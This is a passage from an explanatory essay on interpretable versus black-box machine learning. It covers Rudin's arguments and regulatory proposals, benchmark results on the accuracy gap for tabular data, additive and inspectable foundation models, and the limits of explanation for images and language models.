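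COMPAS also uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. A computer found the rules by minimising this quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the model gains another rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

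Rudin makes two proposals for regulation. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies using it.

Defenders of post-hoc methods accept much of this. Cinà and colleagues say that developers should prefer a simple, readable model whenever possible. They defend explained black boxes for the remaining cases, arguing that people can learn to use an imperfect tool. Researchers often misuse p-values, for instance, but that isn't a good reason to give up significance tests. They also think that explanations of single predictions work better for health records than for images. A doctor can understand an explanation that singles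 out a patient's glucose level, but a bright patch on a scan may not mean the same thing to the doctor as it does in the network's calculation.

Rudin is sometimes too optimistic about what explanations would reveal. The X-ray network that Zech and colleagues studied picked up on the word "portable", which marks images from mobile equipment. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, this problem would never have gone unnoticed. The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that people can easily miss such a clue on a saliency map.

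### The accuracy cost on tabular data

The dispute depends partly on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth for *tabular data*, meaning data in rows and columns, such as hospital records and loan applications. When the features were meaningful, simple and complex models often did about equally well. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an earlier finding by Hand that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends that developers start with a simple model and measure what they would gain from a more complex one.

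The black boxes have since improved. *TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that ranks methods by Elo rating, the system that chess players use. Two methods "play" on each dataset, and the one with the smaller error wins. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. It also describes a second measure, *improvability*, which is how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's, as an average across datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give results for 99 entries on 51 datasets, including these:

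| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Many decision trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, tuned | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model, tuned | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

The Explainable Boosting Machine is a current version of the GA2M. A *tabular foundation model* is a network trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given the labelled cases in a new table as input, it predicts outcomes for the other cases.

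By these ratings, LightGBM would beat the additive model on about 71% of datasets, but its average improvability is only 3.5 points better. Kumo-Tabular would beat the additive model on about 98%. If the error is one minus the AUC, an improvability of 20.6% roughly means that when a readable model has an AUC of 0.858, the best model would have about 0.887. That gap is larger than the 0.02 by which the 1990s neural network beat logistic regression on the 14,199 pneumonia patients.

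Most of this gap is recent. In the original TabArena results, the top method was 37 points ahead of LightGBM, which means it would beat LightGBM about 55% of the time. In the 2026 table, the top method would beat it about 96% of the time. Rudin's claim that a trade-off isn't inevitable still holds, but the expectation that all good methods will perform about equally on tabular data looks out of date.

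Not every comparison shows a large gap in accuracy. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models were typically two to four percentage points more accurate than tree-based methods, and *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found gains typically below one point on four datasets. Both tested models from before 2026. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models do worse where many features interact at once but remain competitive on small tables.

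In *BAM*, Koike (2026) found that the Explainable Boosting Machine with pair terms did at least as well on three yes-or-no tasks as a neural network and XGBoost, another tree-based method. But in predicting hourly bicycle rentals, the better of these two black boxes had an error about 18% lower than the Explainable Boosting Machine's.

Koike also doubts that the readable models in such comparisons are readable enough, because the curves and heat maps of a GA2M can be so jagged that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative adds up 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or valley over one pair of features. On the bicycle data, its typical error was 66 rentals, compared with 49 for the Explainable Boosting Machine with pair terms and 100 for the one without. Making a model easy enough to check can therefore reduce its accuracy, even among models already called interpretable.

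Another approach is to make part of a foundation model inspectable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last layer of such models so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The user can see how much each case counted. On 55 datasets, the models performed about as well as existing ones. But the rest of the network, which determines which cases are similar, stays opaque. In the pneumonia case, a doctor might have seen that a patient resembled many earlier asthmatics who survived, and found this reassuring.

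Rudin also replies that benchmarks keep the dataset fixed, so they can't measure the benefit of correcting the data. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

The ratings also measure only how well a method does on its objective, so it makes sense to give something up for extra accuracy mainly when the objective is close to the real goal. A more accurate model of the pneumonia data would have learned the asthma pattern at least as well.

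### Images and language

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy on images, and that interpretability is harder to define for them. Rudin proposes building some interpretability into the network, for example by having it compare parts of a new image with parts of known ones, and believes developers can do this without losing accuracy. Using saliency maps to explain an ordinary network instead can be nearly useless. In one of Rudin's examples, the map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute.

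Rudin's preferred option isn't currently available for language models, because nobody has built a readable model that can do what they do. The milder of the two regulatory proposals would change little, since the interpretable method would score so badly that almost any developer could justify the black box. That leaves studying the network after training or managing without an explanation.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't show how the whole works, which people need to know for safety. They want researchers to work out a network's functional organisation with the strategies that biologists use on organisms. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, doubts that explanations will ever catch up as models grow. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because a model can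 be useful even when both it and its explanation are wrong.

That may be true of a model that drafts letters, if a doctor checks and corrects each one. It is much less reassuring when a mistake is hard to see or undo. London's approach could help separate these cases, since a hospital can approve a language model for one task and test it on that task. The hospital would then have to stop its staff from using the model for anything else, which is difficult because it will attempt almost any request.
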